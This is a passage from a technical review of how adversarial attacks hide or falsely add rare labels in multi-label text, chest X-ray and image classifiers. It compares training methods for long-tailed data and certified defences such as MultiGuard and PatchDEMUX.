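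The study gives six more examples in which changing one word makes the classifier miss a rare label. In all of them, the label dropped from fourth or fifth place to sixth or seventh. The classifier had originally got these labels right by only a small margin, which is the most direct of the possible reasons for fragility in the mathematical analysis.

The cutoff may make this worse on Wikipedia-31K, where the average article has 18.6 true labels for only five places, and "wiki" and "wikipedia" can take two of them. But the average product in AmazonCat-13K has only about five labels, and the gap between rare and common labels still exceeds 30 points, so a shortage of places can't fully explain the gap.

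Many attacks also pushed a label well past the cutoff. When the researchers changed 2% of the words, most attacks lowered the target label's probability by 80% to 100% of its original value.

The changes may not always have preserved the true labels. In an example from the 2021 preprint of the study, the attack hid the label "motion-activated switches" by changing "occupancy sensor" to "occupancy camera", which arguably describes a different product. In another, it hid "trim kits" by replacing "sharp", apparently the brand name, with "acute". A high similarity score doesn't rule out such changes. If rare labels depend more often on a single specific word, replacing that word may also be more likely to make the label wrong.

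### Effects on the other labels

Hiding one label often displaced others. After a successful attack, 77% to 88% of the other four labels in the original top five stayed there. The worst case was APLC-XLNet on AmazonCat-13K, where nearly one of the four dropped out on average.

Qaraei and Babbar describe the attacks as highly unnoticeable, partly because the probabilities of the other labels changed by less than 0.0002 on average. But that average covers thousands of labels, most of which have nothing to do with the document. Multiplied by the number of labels, it gives a total change of 2.4 to 4.3 per document, compared with 0.27 to 0.57 for the target label. The study doesn't break down these side effects by label frequency, so its results can't show whether attacks on common labels tend to affect rare ones too.

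### Rebalanced loss functions

If small margins make rare labels easy to hide, training that raises their scores should help. The researchers tested this with loss functions designed to improve accuracy on rare labels, with no thought of attacks. The rebalanced loss for one document is

$$L = \sum_j \left[C_j W_j\,\ell^+_j + \ell^-_j\right], \qquad C_j = \frac{1-0.9}{1-0.9^{\,n_j}}, \qquad W_j = \frac{2}{p_j} - 1.$$

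Here $\ell^+_j$ is the loss for a label that is present and $\ell^-_j$ the loss for one that is absent. The factor $C_j$ depends on $n_j$, the number of training documents with the label. It is 1 for a label with one document, 0.15 for ten and about 0.10 for fifty or more, so it is nearly the same for moderately common and very common labels.

The second factor, $W_j$, compensates for labels that apply to a document but are missing from the data. Here $p_j$ is the estimated chance that label $j$ appears in the data when it applies to a document. This chance is lower for rare labels, and a value of 0.5 triples the weight. For each model and dataset, the researchers used either $W_j$ alone or both factors, whichever predicted labels better.

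They then attacked the rebalanced classifiers on documents that the ordinary classifiers had got right. For the rarest group of labels, the success rate of hiding attacks was 10 to 40 points lower than with the ordinary loss. Part of the improvement came from higher initial scores for rare labels, which supports the margin explanation. However, this comparison is less reliable than the one between frequency groups, because a rebalanced classifier might get some of those documents wrong even without an attack.

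On Wikipedia-31K, rebalancing made common labels less robust. The researchers attribute this mostly to "wiki" and "wikipedia", which receive tiny weights. Some loss of this kind is hard to avoid when a classifier can report only five labels. Losing the tag "wikipedia" on a Wikipedia article would hardly matter in practice, but losing a common label such as a drug's main side effect would. The researchers mention no similar drop on AmazonCat-13K.

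Qaraei and Babbar didn't test adversarial training, because running BERT many times for every training document would be very expensive.

### Chest X-rays: mostly averages over diseases

Chest X-ray classifiers are also a natural test because one image can show several diseases, some much rarer than others. But early studies seldom measured diseases separately. Asgari Taghanaki, Das and Hamarneh (2018), in *Vulnerability Analysis of Chest X-Ray Image Classification Against Adversarial Attacks*, used ChestX-ray14, a collection of 112,120 images with 14 disease labels, but merged all the diseases into one class. Gradient-based attacks with full access to the classifier reduced its accuracy on 200 test images from about 70% to 1% or less. Because the diseases were merged, these results don't show which were easiest to hide.

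Two years later, in *A Thorough Comparison Study on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rao, Cao and colleagues (2020) kept six labels separate in CheXpert, a set of 224,316 X-rays, and reported the average area under the ROC curve (AUC). A disease's AUC is the chance that a random X-ray with the disease gets a higher score than a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. With an L∞ budget of 0.3, PGD lowered one network's average AUC from 0.88 to 0.03. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, that budget let each pixel shift by about 77 grey levels, which is a large change.

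Attacks on chosen diseases performed poorly in tests by Rao's team. The label frequencies in those tests depended partly on how the team counted findings that CheXpert marks as uncertain. The team counted uncertain cases of atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung) and edema (fluid in the lungs) as present, and uncertain cases of the other findings as absent. The same disease could therefore be rarer or more common in another study of the same images.

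In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Diagnostic Models by Adversarial Attack*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) attacked CheXNet, a classifier for the 14 diseases in ChestX-ray14, with much smaller budgets. A one-step attack with a budget of 2/255 lowered overall AUC from 0.81 to 0.56, and a four-step attack with a budget of 4/255 lowered it to 0.31.

They also made CheXNet report two false diseases on one X-ray. The image showed effusion (fluid around the lungs), an enlarged heart and atelectasis. The attack raised the probability of hernia, the rarest disease in the collection, to 92% and that of a mass to 98%. The probabilities of the three correct diseases all fell below 3%. One image can't establish how often this works, but it does show that rarity doesn't always protect a label from being falsely reported under attack.

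Over the whole test set, the clearest change was in infiltration, a common and loosely defined shadowing of the lung. Xu's team counted how often CheXNet predicted infiltration together with another disease. Across 22,433 images, the attack raised this count from about 38,000 to 210,000, an average of more than nine per image. The attack therefore probably added rarer diseases to the predictions as well.

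Tsai, Lin and Lee (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, did compare diagnoses, but only the most common ones. They changed one pixel at a time in X-rays from the five largest groups in ChestX-ray14:

| Labels on the X-ray | Images |
|---|---|
| None (normal) | 60,361 |
| Infiltration only | 9,547 |
| Atelectasis only | 4,215 |
| Effusion only | 3,955 |
| Nodule only | 2,705 |

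The collection has 247 different combinations of labels, most with fewer than 100 images, so the test leaves out the rare diseases. Normal X-rays were the easiest to change. Normal was the most common diagnosis, but it had no training examples because Tsai and colleagues had excluded normal X-rays from training to stop the classifier from predicting "normal" for everything. The result is therefore weak evidence that common diagnoses are more fragile.

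### A recent attack that generates new X-rays

Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, used an image generator instead of a pixel budget. Their attack adds noise to an encoded X-ray and reconstructs it with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, using a prompt that contains an artificial word. It adjusts how the text encoder represents the prompt to search for a reconstruction that misleads the classifier. For images with several diseases, the attack succeeds only if the classifier misses every disease present, regardless of how its other predictions change.

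The attack has no ε to compare with the earlier budgets. The researchers instead report an average structural similarity of 0.91 to the original, where 1 means identical. They also tested a classifier for atelectasis alone, which gives the only result for a single disease:

| Network | All diseases: AUC before and after | Atelectasis only: AUC before and after |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 0.83 → 0.49 | 0.79 → 0.39 |
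| ResNet | 0.78 → 0.45 | 0.76 → 0.56 |
| EfficientNet | 0.80 → 0.44 | 0.68 → 0.40 |

On DenseNet, performance on atelectasis fell more than the average over all diseases, but on the other two networks it fell less. This comparison is rough because the atelectasis results come from separate classifiers and a separate attack.

A clinician's interpretation stayed the same for 95.9% of the altered images in the atelectasis test, but for only 73.8% in the test with several diseases. In the remaining quarter of the images in the second test, the attack may have changed the visible signs of disease, so the classifier's new prediction could have been correct. A future comparison of rare and common diseases would need this check for each disease, since a generator may be worse at preserving signs that were rare in its training data.

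### Rarity and the visual character of a disease

How easily a classifier recognises a disease depends on more than the number of examples. On unaltered images from ChestX-ray14, *Med-DGTN* reports its highest AUC, 0.945, for hernia and its lowest, 0.739, for infiltration. All six rival methods in the comparison also scored higher on hernia than on infiltration. A hernia visible on a chest X-ray has a fairly distinctive shape, whereas infiltration can look like several other things. Tsai's team interviewed a chest doctor who thought one X-ray labelled "infiltration" was normal.

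Prevalence doesn't distort this comparison, but the small number of hernia cases makes it noisy. The seven methods' scores for hernia range from 0.767 to 0.945.

If the same pattern held under attack, a label's visual character would predict its robustness better than its rarity would. None of the X-ray studies above tests this, and a high AUC doesn't guarantee large margins.

Pneumonia shows how hard it is to separate the effect of a label's rarity from the effect of its difficulty. In *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021) found that adversarially trained classifiers were less accurate and less stable on pneumonia than an ordinary classifier. They suggest this may be because pneumonia is rare, with only 2.4% of CheXpert images positive for it. But pneumonia is also hard to recognise, with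 the fourth-lowest AUC of the 14 diseases in *Med-DGTN*'s results. Han's finding is also limited to clean images, so it doesn't measure how much an attack would reduce performance.

A controlled experiment could settle the question by making a common disease artificially rare. Researchers could delete most of the training images that show an enlarged heart, retrain the classifier and attack it with the same budget. The disease would look the same but have fewer training examples. Han and colleagues trained on 1% and 10% of their images, but they sampled from the whole collection, which made every disease scarcer.

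### Relevance to photographs and malware

The text results agree with the MS-COCO finding that "person" takes the largest perturbation to hide. But the explanation may differ for photographs, where van Thiel found no sign that rare labels have smaller margins when they are present. Attacks that make an absent label appear also work much better on photographs than on text, since an attacker can adjust every pixel slightly and doesn't have to find a suitable word.

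The gap is unlikely to be the same size in most photograph collections, because even their rarer labels tend to have far more examples than a typical Wikipedia-31K label. A large enough attack budget can also hide any difference, as on VOC.

Among the malware classifiers, the spyware classifier is most like the text classifiers, because it relies partly on app-store descriptions. Its rare labels might depend on a few telling words, which a spyware maker could easily replace. But unlike the text classifiers, it doesn't output a fixed number of labels, so rare labels don't have to outrank common ones.

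## Evidence from classifiers trained on unbalanced classes

Most research on how rarity affects robustness uses single-label classifiers, which assign each image to exactly one class. This research is relevant to multi-label models because each label is a choice between two classes, "present" and "absent", which are usually very unequal in size. A hiding attack targets inputs from the "present" class, which is usually the rare one, and a showing attack targets inputs from the "absent" class.

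### The best boundary lies closer to the rare class

Cho, Lee and Kim (2025) prove in *Long-Tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* that imbalance alone can make a rare class easier to attack. Their theorem describes the best possible classifier for a known distribution, so the result does not depend on a shortage of training examples.

In their model, an input has $n$ features, each normally distributed with variance 1. Each feature has mean $\eta$ in the common class and $-\eta$ in the rare class, and the common class is $r$ times as frequent. The classifier takes a weighted sum of the features, adds a constant $b$, and reports the common class if the result is positive. The attacker can change every feature by up to $\varepsilon$, which is less than $\eta$.

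Since the features are interchangeable, the best classifier weights them equally, and only the choice of $b$ remains. If the weight vector has length 1, the weighted sum has a mean of $\sqrt{n}\,\eta$ in the common class and $-\sqrt{n}\,\eta$ in the rare one, and the attacker can shift it by $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$. The values of $b$ that give the fewest errors on clean and on attacked inputs are

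$$b_{\text{ordinary}} = \frac{\ln r}{2\sqrt{n}\,\eta}, \qquad b_{\text{robust}} = \frac{\ln r}{2\sqrt{n}\,(\eta-\varepsilon)}.$$

For either value of $b$, the error rates on the rare class are

$$\text{clean: } \Phi\left(-\sqrt{n}\,\eta + b\right), \qquad \text{attacked: } \Phi\left(-\sqrt{n}\,(\eta-\varepsilon) + b\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The formulas for the common class have $-b$ in place of $b$.

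For example, four features with $\eta = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$ give $\sqrt{n}\,\eta = 2$ and $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon = 1$. When the classes are equally common, $b$ is 0 and the boundary lies halfway between the two class centres, 2 from each. With an imbalance of 100 to 1, the ordinary optimum moves the boundary 1.15 towards the rare class, so it is only 0.85 from that class's centre. The attack shifts inputs by 1, enough to push a typical rare input across the boundary.

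| Error rate | Equal classes, b = 0 | 100 to 1, ordinary optimum, b = 1.15 | 100 to 1, robust optimum, b = 2.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare class, clean | 2.3% | 19.8% | 61.9% |
| Rare class, attacked | 15.9% | 56.0% | 90.4% |
| Common class, clean | 2.3% | 0.08% | under 0.01% |
| Common class, attacked | 15.9% | 1.6% | 0.05% |

The classifier that makes the fewest errors under attack has its boundary beyond the centre of the rare class, so it misclassifies most rare inputs even without an attack. The attack brings the two classes closer together, which makes inputs more ambiguous, so predicting the common class more often minimizes total errors. Cho and colleagues conclude that adversarial training on unbalanced data leaves the rare class less robust than ordinary training does.

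In this example, the rare class is both harder to recognise and easier to attack. The attack flips 45% of the rare inputs that the ordinary optimum classifies correctly, compared with 14% when the classes are equal. For a multi-label model, this predicts that an attacker can easily hide a rare label but will find it hard to make the model report one falsely. False reports could still do a lot of damage, because with 100 common inputs for every rare one, a 1.6% error rate on the common inputs produces more than three false reports for each rare input that the classifier still detects.

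The size of the effect depends on the label's frequency. The average spyware label appears in 13% of apps. For a label that frequent, with the same feature values and attack, the ordinary optimum would miss 6% of true cases without an attack and 30% under attack.

Moving the boundary back to the midpoint would cut the error rate on attacked rare inputs from 56% to 16% but raise the rate on common inputs from 1.6% to 16%. Designers of a multi-label model can make this tradeoff separately for each label by changing its threshold after training.

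A real network can gain more from adversarial training than this model allows, because it can also learn to rely on features that are harder to change. All the features in the model are equally easy to attack, so training can only move the boundary.

### Balanced robustness

Robust accuracy, the share of attacked inputs that a classifier gets right, can be high even when the classifier does poorly on a rare class. In the example above, the robust optimum has a robust accuracy of 99.1%, compared with 97.9% for the ordinary optimum, but it gets 90% of attacked rare inputs wrong. A classifier that always answered "common" would score 99.0%.

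Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *TAET*, recommend measuring balanced robustness instead:

$$\text{balanced robustness} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C} \frac{TP_i}{TP_i + FN_i},$$

where $C$ is the number of classes and the counts come from attacked inputs. This is the average recall under attack, with equal weight for every class. It is 71% for the ordinary optimum, 55% for the robust optimum and 50% for the classifier that always answers "common". With the boundary at the midpoint it is 84%, the highest of the four, although that boundary has the lowest robust accuracy.

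Balanced robustness equals robust accuracy when the test set has the same number of examples in each class. The standard CIFAR-10 test set is balanced, so the two measures differ only when researchers also make the test data unbalanced. Wang and colleagues appear to have done so, since their percentages fit a test set with 278 images of dogs and 100 of trucks.

### Making a class rare on purpose

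To study imbalance, researchers delete images from a balanced collection so that each class has fewer than the one before. In CIFAR-10-LT, a long-tailed version of CIFAR-10, an imbalance of 50 to 1 leaves 5,000 images of airplanes and 100 of trucks. Removing images this way is close to a controlled experiment, which the chest X-ray studies lacked.

*Adversarial Robustness under Long-Tailed Distribution* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) started this line of research. With adversarial training, accuracy under AutoAttack was 35.5% when the imbalance was 10 to 1 and 26.0% when it was 100 to 1. The more unbalanced sets also contain fewer images, so to separate the two effects, the researchers trained on a balanced set with the same total number of images as the long-tailed one. With that set, accuracy fell in all classes, whereas with the long-tailed set the common classes became more robust than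 they were with balanced data. This fits the theorem, in which moving the boundary protects the common class but makes the rare one more vulnerable.

They also found that some corrections for imbalance only seem to improve robustness. Rescaling the network's final weights according to class size raised accuracy under PGD from 29.3% to 39.1%, but left it at 28.2% under AutoAttack. Rescaling had changed the size of the scores, which made PGD's gradients less useful and weakened the attack.

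The full method developed by Wu and colleagues, RoBal, has several parts, but one of them does most of the work. Yue, Mou and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions*, kept only the balanced softmax loss. For an image of class $y$ with scores $z_i$ and class sizes $n_i$, its usual form is

$$L = -\log\frac{n_y\,e^{z_y}}{\sum_i n_i\,e^{z_i}}.$$

The class sizes give common classes an advantage during training, so the network must learn higher scores for rare classes to compensate. At test time the classifier uses the scores alone. In the two-class example, this would put the boundary back at the midpoint. On CIFAR-10-LT, the simplified method reached 29.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, the same as full RoBal, in about half the training time. Adversarial training without the correction reached 26.8%.

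### How much of the loss comes from the attack

Cho and colleagues report accuracy on clean and attacked images separately for the rarest classes, so readers can estimate the share of correct answers that the attack removes. Their PGD attack could change each pixel value by up to 8 grey levels. The rarest class in CIFAR-10-LT is "truck". For CIFAR-100-LT, a similar set with 100 classes, they averaged the results for the ten rarest.

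| Data and training method | All classes, clean → attacked | Correct answers lost | Rarest classes, clean → attacked | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-LT, 50 to 1: adversarial training | 52.7% → 29.3% | 44% | 12.7% → 1.0% | 92% |
| With balanced softmax | 68.4% → 35.9% | 48% | 63.2% → 22.0% | 65% |
| With self-distillation | 70.8% → 38.9% | 45% | 73.8% → 36.9% | 50% |
| CIFAR-100-LT, 10 to 1: adversarial training | 42.7% → 17.3% | 59% | 20.4% → 7.7% | 62% |
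| With balanced softmax | 45.4% → 18.0% | 60% | 33.1% → 12.4% | 63% |
| With self-distillation | 46.1% → 22.4% | 51% | 38.9% → 17.9% | 54% |

On CIFAR-10-LT, standard adversarial training leaves trucks hard to recognise and very easy to attack. On CIFAR-100-LT, the rarest classes also have much lower accuracy under attack, but the attack removes almost the same share of their correct answers as it does for all classes, so most of their disadvantage comes from poor recognition of clean images. The milder imbalance in CIFAR-100-LT may explain the difference, but the two datasets also contain different kinds of objects.

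Cho and colleagues found that, under perturbations of up to 2 grey levels, an ordinary network was more robust on rare classes than an adversarially trained one, as their theorem predicts. This advantage can't hold at 8 grey levels if attacks of that size reduce the ordinary network's accuracy to 0%, as PGD did in tests by Wu and colleagues.

The self-distillation method first trains a "teacher" network on a balanced set, made by repeating images from rare classes and dropping some from common ones. The main network then trains on the full unbalanced data with the balanced softmax loss. It also learns to make the same predictions on attacked images as the teacher makes on clean ones.

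On CIFAR-100-LT, the teacher's accuracy under attack was 14.1% on the rarest classes and 14.9% on all classes, so the gap almost disappeared. The teacher's balanced training set added no new images of rare classes. This suggests that much of the gap comes from the class proportions in the training data and can shrink without collecting more rare examples.

The abstract reports a gain of 20.3 percentage points for trucks, the rarest class in CIFAR-10-LT. That figure compares the networks at the end of training, when RoBal's accuracy on attacked truck images had dropped to 15.9%. At each network's best point during training, self-distillation reached 36.9% and RoBal 33.1%, a difference of 3.8 points.

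### Weighting classes by how badly they do

Balanced softmax corrects for the number of images in each class, but a class can be difficult for other reasons. TAET, the method of Wang and colleagues, therefore uses each class's loss. It uses ordinary training for the first 40 of 100 epochs, then switches to adversarial training with a loss function that weights classes equally and penalises large differences between their losses.

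Here are the clean and attacked accuracies for the five rarest classes at an imbalance of 10 to 1. The training sizes are approximate.

| Class | Training images | Adversarial training | With balanced softmax | TAET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1,390 | 51.1% → 14.7% | 58.6% → 23.0% | 56.1% → 23.7% |
| Frog | 1,080 | 62.3% → 17.7% | 73.5% → 27.0% | 79.1% → 34.8% |
| Horse | 830 | 63.9% → 19.3% | 70.5% → 21.7% | 72.3% → 32.5% |
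| Ship | 650 | 64.3% → 17.1% | 78.3% → 21.7% | 80.6% → 36.3% |
| Truck | 500 | 54.0% → 10.0% | 66.0% → 19.0% | 77.0% → 27.0% |

Under attack, TAET is more accurate than balanced softmax on all five classes, but it barely helps with dogs, and correctly classifying 8 more trucks out of about 100 could be chance. Dogs have the most training images of the five classes but the lowest accuracy with TAET, on both clean and attacked images.

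The improvement was much smaller on medical data. On DermaMNIST, a set of 10,015 skin images in seven diagnostic classes with an imbalance of 59 to 1, balanced robustness under AutoAttack was 21.7% for TAET and 21.0% for balanced softmax. Wang and colleagues note that results for the rarest diagnoses varied widely with every method.

### Larger training perturbations for rare classes

Another approach is to change the attack used in training. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Long Tail*, give rare classes larger perturbations and common classes smaller ones. If $K_y$ is the size of the largest class divided by the size of class $y$, and $P(y)$ is the share of training images in class $y$, the training budget for that class is

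$$\varepsilon_y = (1-\alpha)\,\varepsilon + \alpha\,\varepsilon\,\frac{\sqrt{\ln K_y}}{\sum_{y'} P(y')\sqrt{\ln K_{y'}}}.$$

The average budget over all images stays at $\varepsilon$, and $\alpha$ controls how much the classes differ. For CIFAR-10-LT with a class imbalance of 50 to 1, an average budget of 8 grey levels and the researchers' setting of $\alpha = 0.3$, airplanes get 5.6 grey levels and trucks get 12.9. The budget also rises gradually from zero over most of the training run.

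In a two-class model, a stronger attack on the rare class moves the best boundary back towards the common class. Zhang and colleagues derive attack budgets that make the two classes equally robust, but these exist only if the imbalance is mild compared with the distance between the classes. In the four-feature example, the imbalance would have to be below about 7 to 1. The researchers say that the square-root formula depends on their simplified assumptions and that the general pattern matters more.

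Their experiments define the tail as the 80% of classes with the fewest images, or eight of the ten classes in CIFAR-10-LT. The table gives accuracy under PGD for those eight. The figure for the other two classes, airplanes and automobiles, is calculated from the overall average. The balanced-softmax networks also used extra data augmentation.

| Training method | 10 to 1: two common classes | 10 to 1: other eight | 100 to 1: two common classes | 100 to 1: other eight |
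|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 78% | 24% | 82% | 11% |
| With adaptive perturbations | 73% | 28% | 81% | 14% |
| With balanced softmax | 73% | 40% | 69% | 26% |
| With balanced softmax and adaptive perturbations | 67% | 44% | 67% | 32% |

Under standard adversarial training, the two common classes become slightly more robust as the imbalance grows, while the other eight lose more than half their accuracy. Adaptive perturbations narrow the gap in every case, partly by making the common classes less robust. The benefit depends on the network. With an imbalance of 50 to 1 and balanced softmax, adaptive perturbations raised accuracy on the eight rarer classes from 28.6% to 36.0% in a large network but only from 31.5% to 32.5% in the smaller ResNet-18.

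### Classes of equal size also differ

Rarity can't explain the whole gap, because robustness varies widely between classes even when they all have the same number of images. Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, measured accuracy under PGD for each class of the balanced CIFAR-10:

| Class | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
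| Automobile | 71.6% |
| Truck | 66.8% |
| Airplane | 63.8% |
| Ship | 63.1% |
| Horse | 59.5% |
| Frog | 57.4% |
| Bird | 39.1% |
| Dog | 38.6% |
| Deer | 36.7% |
| Cat | 25.3% |

Automobiles were the most robust class and cats the least robust under PGD with all four training methods tested. One method, TRADES, raised overall accuracy but widened the gap between the two classes from 46 to 51 points.

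The pattern seems to come more from the images than from the choice of network. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that different network designs and training settings had trouble with much the same classes, and that adversarial training usually made the differences between classes larger. They suggest that a class is weak when another class looks similar, as cats and dogs do. Tian and colleagues likewise found that attacked images were usually assigned to a similar class, and that dogs were almost never classified as trucks.

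This complicates the long-tailed results, because the two most common classes in CIFAR-10-LT, airplanes and automobiles, are more robust than the others even in balanced data. Their average accuracy under attack in that data is 68%, compared with 48% for the other eight classes, a gap of about 19 points. With standard adversarial training, the gap is 53 points at an imbalance of 10 to 1 and 72 points at 100 to 1. The comparison is rough because the studies used different networks, but it suggests that imbalance greatly widens the existing gap. Yue and colleagues had described this as an open question in 2024.

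Trucks give the clearest sign that rarity affects robustness, since they are the second most robust class when the data is balanced. Their accuracy under attack fell from 66.8% with balanced data to 1.0% with an imbalance of 50 to 1 and only 100 training images. Self-distillation raised it to 36.9%, which is close to the average for all classes but far below the balanced result.

Results for the cat class show that a class's size relative to the classes it is easily confused with can matter more than its absolute size. Wu and colleagues report higher accuracy for cats in CIFAR-10-LT than in the full balanced set, although CIFAR-10-LT has about three-quarters fewer cat images. In CIFAR-10-LT, cat images outnumber dog images by more than two to one. Wang and colleagues found that cats were again a weak class with balanced softmax, which removes this advantage.

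### Why multi-label models may behave differently

A single-label classifier reports only the class with the highest score, so an attacker can make it miss a truck by raising the score for "automobile" above the score for "truck". A multi-label classifier can report both, because each label only has to reach its own threshold. Removing a similar common class may therefore help a rare class in CIFAR-10-LT without helping the corresponding label in a multi-label model. The two classes in the theorem are also mutually exclusive, but they are "present" and "absent", so the theorem describes a single label more closely than the ten-class experiments do.

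Multi-label images also make the defences harder to apply. A photograph of a power pole and a car belongs to a rare group and a common one, so the formula for adaptive perturbations gives it two different budgets. Labels that occur together make it difficult to build a balanced set for a teacher network.

Adversarial training may work less well for rare labels. When a training image shows only a truck, the attack always targets the "truck" label. When it shows a car, a pedestrian and a power pole, PGD raises the total loss over all the labels, and most of the perturbation may go toward changing the first two. The network would then get little training against attacks on "power pole". The single-label studies can't test this or show how often an attack on a common label also changes a rare one.

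Direct evidence from multi-label models supports only part of what the theorem predicts. Rare labels were easier to hide in the text experiments, but van Thiel found no significant sign that rare labels present in a photograph have smaller margins.

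## Certified guarantees for multi-label predictions

Unlike an attack experiment, a certificate also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. A defence without a certificate can fail against later attacks. Melacci and colleagues, for example, broke their own defence for multi-label classifiers with an attack that used the same knowledge of label relations as the defence. However, if certification fails for a label, an attack on that label may or may not exist.

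### Randomised smoothing

Most certificates for large image classifiers rely on randomised smoothing. The method adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of an input and returns the answer that the original "base" classifier gives most often. If an attacker moves the input by an L2 distance $R$, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it, but the old and new clouds still overlap. An answer that the base classifier gave on a share $p$ of the copies must therefore keep a share of at least

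$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{R}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is again the standard normal distribution function. A yes-or-no answer is safe while this share stays above one half, so its certified radius is $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. With $\sigma = 0.5$, a share of 90% gives a radius of 0.64 and a share of 99% gives 1.16.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved that this guarantee is tight, meaning that $p$ alone can't justify a larger radius. The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not the base classifier. It also holds only with high probability, because $p$ is an estimate from a finite number of copies. More noise allows larger radii but makes inputs harder to recognise.

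### MultiGuard: how many true labels survive

Jia, Qu and Gong (2022), in *MultiGuard*, extended smoothing to classifiers that return several labels. To make a prediction, their method works as follows:

1. Make 1,000 copies of the photograph, each with fresh Gaussian noise.
2. Take the base classifier's $k'$ highest-scoring labels on each copy.
3. Count how often each label appears.
4. Return the $k$ labels with the highest counts.

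The certificate requires the true labels, so it is an evaluation tool. It uses the counts to compute a lower limit on each true label's share of the copies and an upper limit on each wrong label's share. These limits hold jointly with 99.9% confidence. It then calculates how far an attack of size $R$ could lower the true labels' shares and raise the wrong labels' shares.

If fewer than $e$ true labels remained among the $k$ returned, at least $k-e+1$ of the returned labels would be wrong, and each would have a share at least as large as that of every missing true label. If the limits rule this out, at least $e$ true labels must remain.

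MultiGuard's main advance is to apply these limits to groups of labels. In an invented example, the base classifier names one label per copy, the smoothed classifier returns three labels, and $\sigma$ and $R$ are both 0.5. The base classifier names the true labels "car", "pedestrian" and "power pole" on 45%, 35% and 8% of the copies. It names the three most frequent wrong labels on 5%, 3% and 2%.

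An attack could lower the share for "car" to 13%, and the limits would then allow three other labels to overtake it. The other two true labels are no safer, so a method that considers each label separately can't certify any of them. But "car" and "pedestrian" together have 80%, and the attack can't reduce this below 44%, so one of them must keep at least 22%. The three wrong labels together start with 10% and can't exceed 39%, so the lowest of them has at most 13%. This is below 22%, so at least one true label stays in the top three.

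Jia and colleagues tested MultiGuard on 500 random images each from VOC 2007, MS-COCO and NUS-WIDE. They compared it with a single-label method from 2020, which computes a separate radius within which each label stays among the top $k$. These are the certified scores on VOC 2007 at an L2 radius of 0.5, with three labels returned per image:

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-label method from 2020 | 24.3% | 51.6% | 33.0% |
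| MultiGuard without the group limits | 23.6% | 48.8% | 31.8% |
| MultiGuard | 31.3% | 66.4% | 42.6% |

The whole improvement comes from the group limits. A precision of 31.3% means that, on average, 0.94 labels out of the three returned are guaranteed to be correct, compared with 0.73 for the older method. Because MultiGuard always returns three labels, even a perfect classifier would reach only 47% precision if VOC 2007 photographs have about 1.4 labels each, like those in VOC 2012.

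For the other two datasets and other radii, the paper plots curves without listing values, and MultiGuard beat the older method there too. A larger $\sigma$ lowered the scores when there was no attack but made them fall more slowly as the radius grew. A larger $k'$ had the opposite effect.

An L2 radius of 0.5 is small but not trivial. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and images are 448 by 448, a change spread evenly across the image can shift each value by only a sixth of a grey level. However, the attacks by Sun and colleagues hid labels using perturbations with average L2 sizes equivalent to about 0.2 to 0.8 on that scale, though on different classifiers.

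### PatchDEMUX: a separate guarantee for each label

An attacker who sticks a printed pattern on an object changes a few pixels completely, which a small L2 budget doesn't allow. *PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) certifies multi-label classifiers against such patches. The attacker may put anything inside one region covering about 2% of the image, roughly 54 by 54 pixels in a 384 by 384 photograph.

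PatchDEMUX treats each label as a separate yes-or-no problem and applies an existing single-label defence to it. Jacob and colleagues use PatchCleanser, which has a set of 36 masks large enough that at least one covers the patch wherever it is. For each label, the defence works as follows:

1. Apply each mask in turn. If the classifier gives the same answer every time, return that answer.
2. Otherwise, take each mask that gave the minority answer and add every possible second mask to it. If the answer stays the same throughout, return it.
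3. If no minority answer passes this test, return the majority answer.

A label is certified if the classifier gets it right on the clean image under every pair of masks. A mask that covers the patch removes the attacker's pixels, so the classifier gets a certified label right whatever second mask is added. A wrong minority answer fails the second step, when second masks are added, because one of them will cover the patch and restore the correct answer.

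The evaluation counts every uncertified label as a false negative if the label is present and as a false positive if it is absent. The table gives average precision as a percentage, calculated with all labels pooled and excluding recall levels below 25%.

| Dataset | Clean, no defence | Clean, with defence | Certified | Certified, using patch location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS-COCO | 91.1 | 85.3 | 41.8 | 44.9 |
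| VOC 2007 | 96.1 | 92.6 | 54.9 | 56.0 |

The defence reduces accuracy on clean images only slightly, but the guarantees are much weaker. One reason is that most labels are absent from any one image. An MS-COCO photograph has about 77 absent labels, so failing to certify just 3% of them adds more than two false positives, almost as many as it has true labels.

The last column shows results for the location-aware method, which uses the fact that a single patch can't be in two places. Suppose a patch in the lower left corner could hide "dog" and "bicycle", but only a patch near the top could hide "person". None of the three labels is certified separately, but any single patch leaves at least one intact. The method counts the vulnerable labels at each patch position and uses the highest count. At 50% certified recall on MS-COCO, this raises certified precision from 51.0% to 56.0%.

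These figures are conservative because they combine the worst position for missed labels with the worst position for false ones, even if the two differ. Certified average precision is 46.0 against an attacker who only wants to hide labels and 49.5 against one who only wants to add them.

In tests on MS-COCO without special training on masked images, location-aware average precision fell from 51.2 for a patch covering 0.5% of the image to 38.0 for 2%, 19.7 for 8% and 6.2 for 32%. The defence is also slow, taking a median of 5.7 seconds per image compared with 0.03 seconds for the undefended classifier. Using 16 masks instead of 36 cuts this to 1.9 seconds and lowers average precision by at most about 2 points.

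### Which labels the guarantees protect

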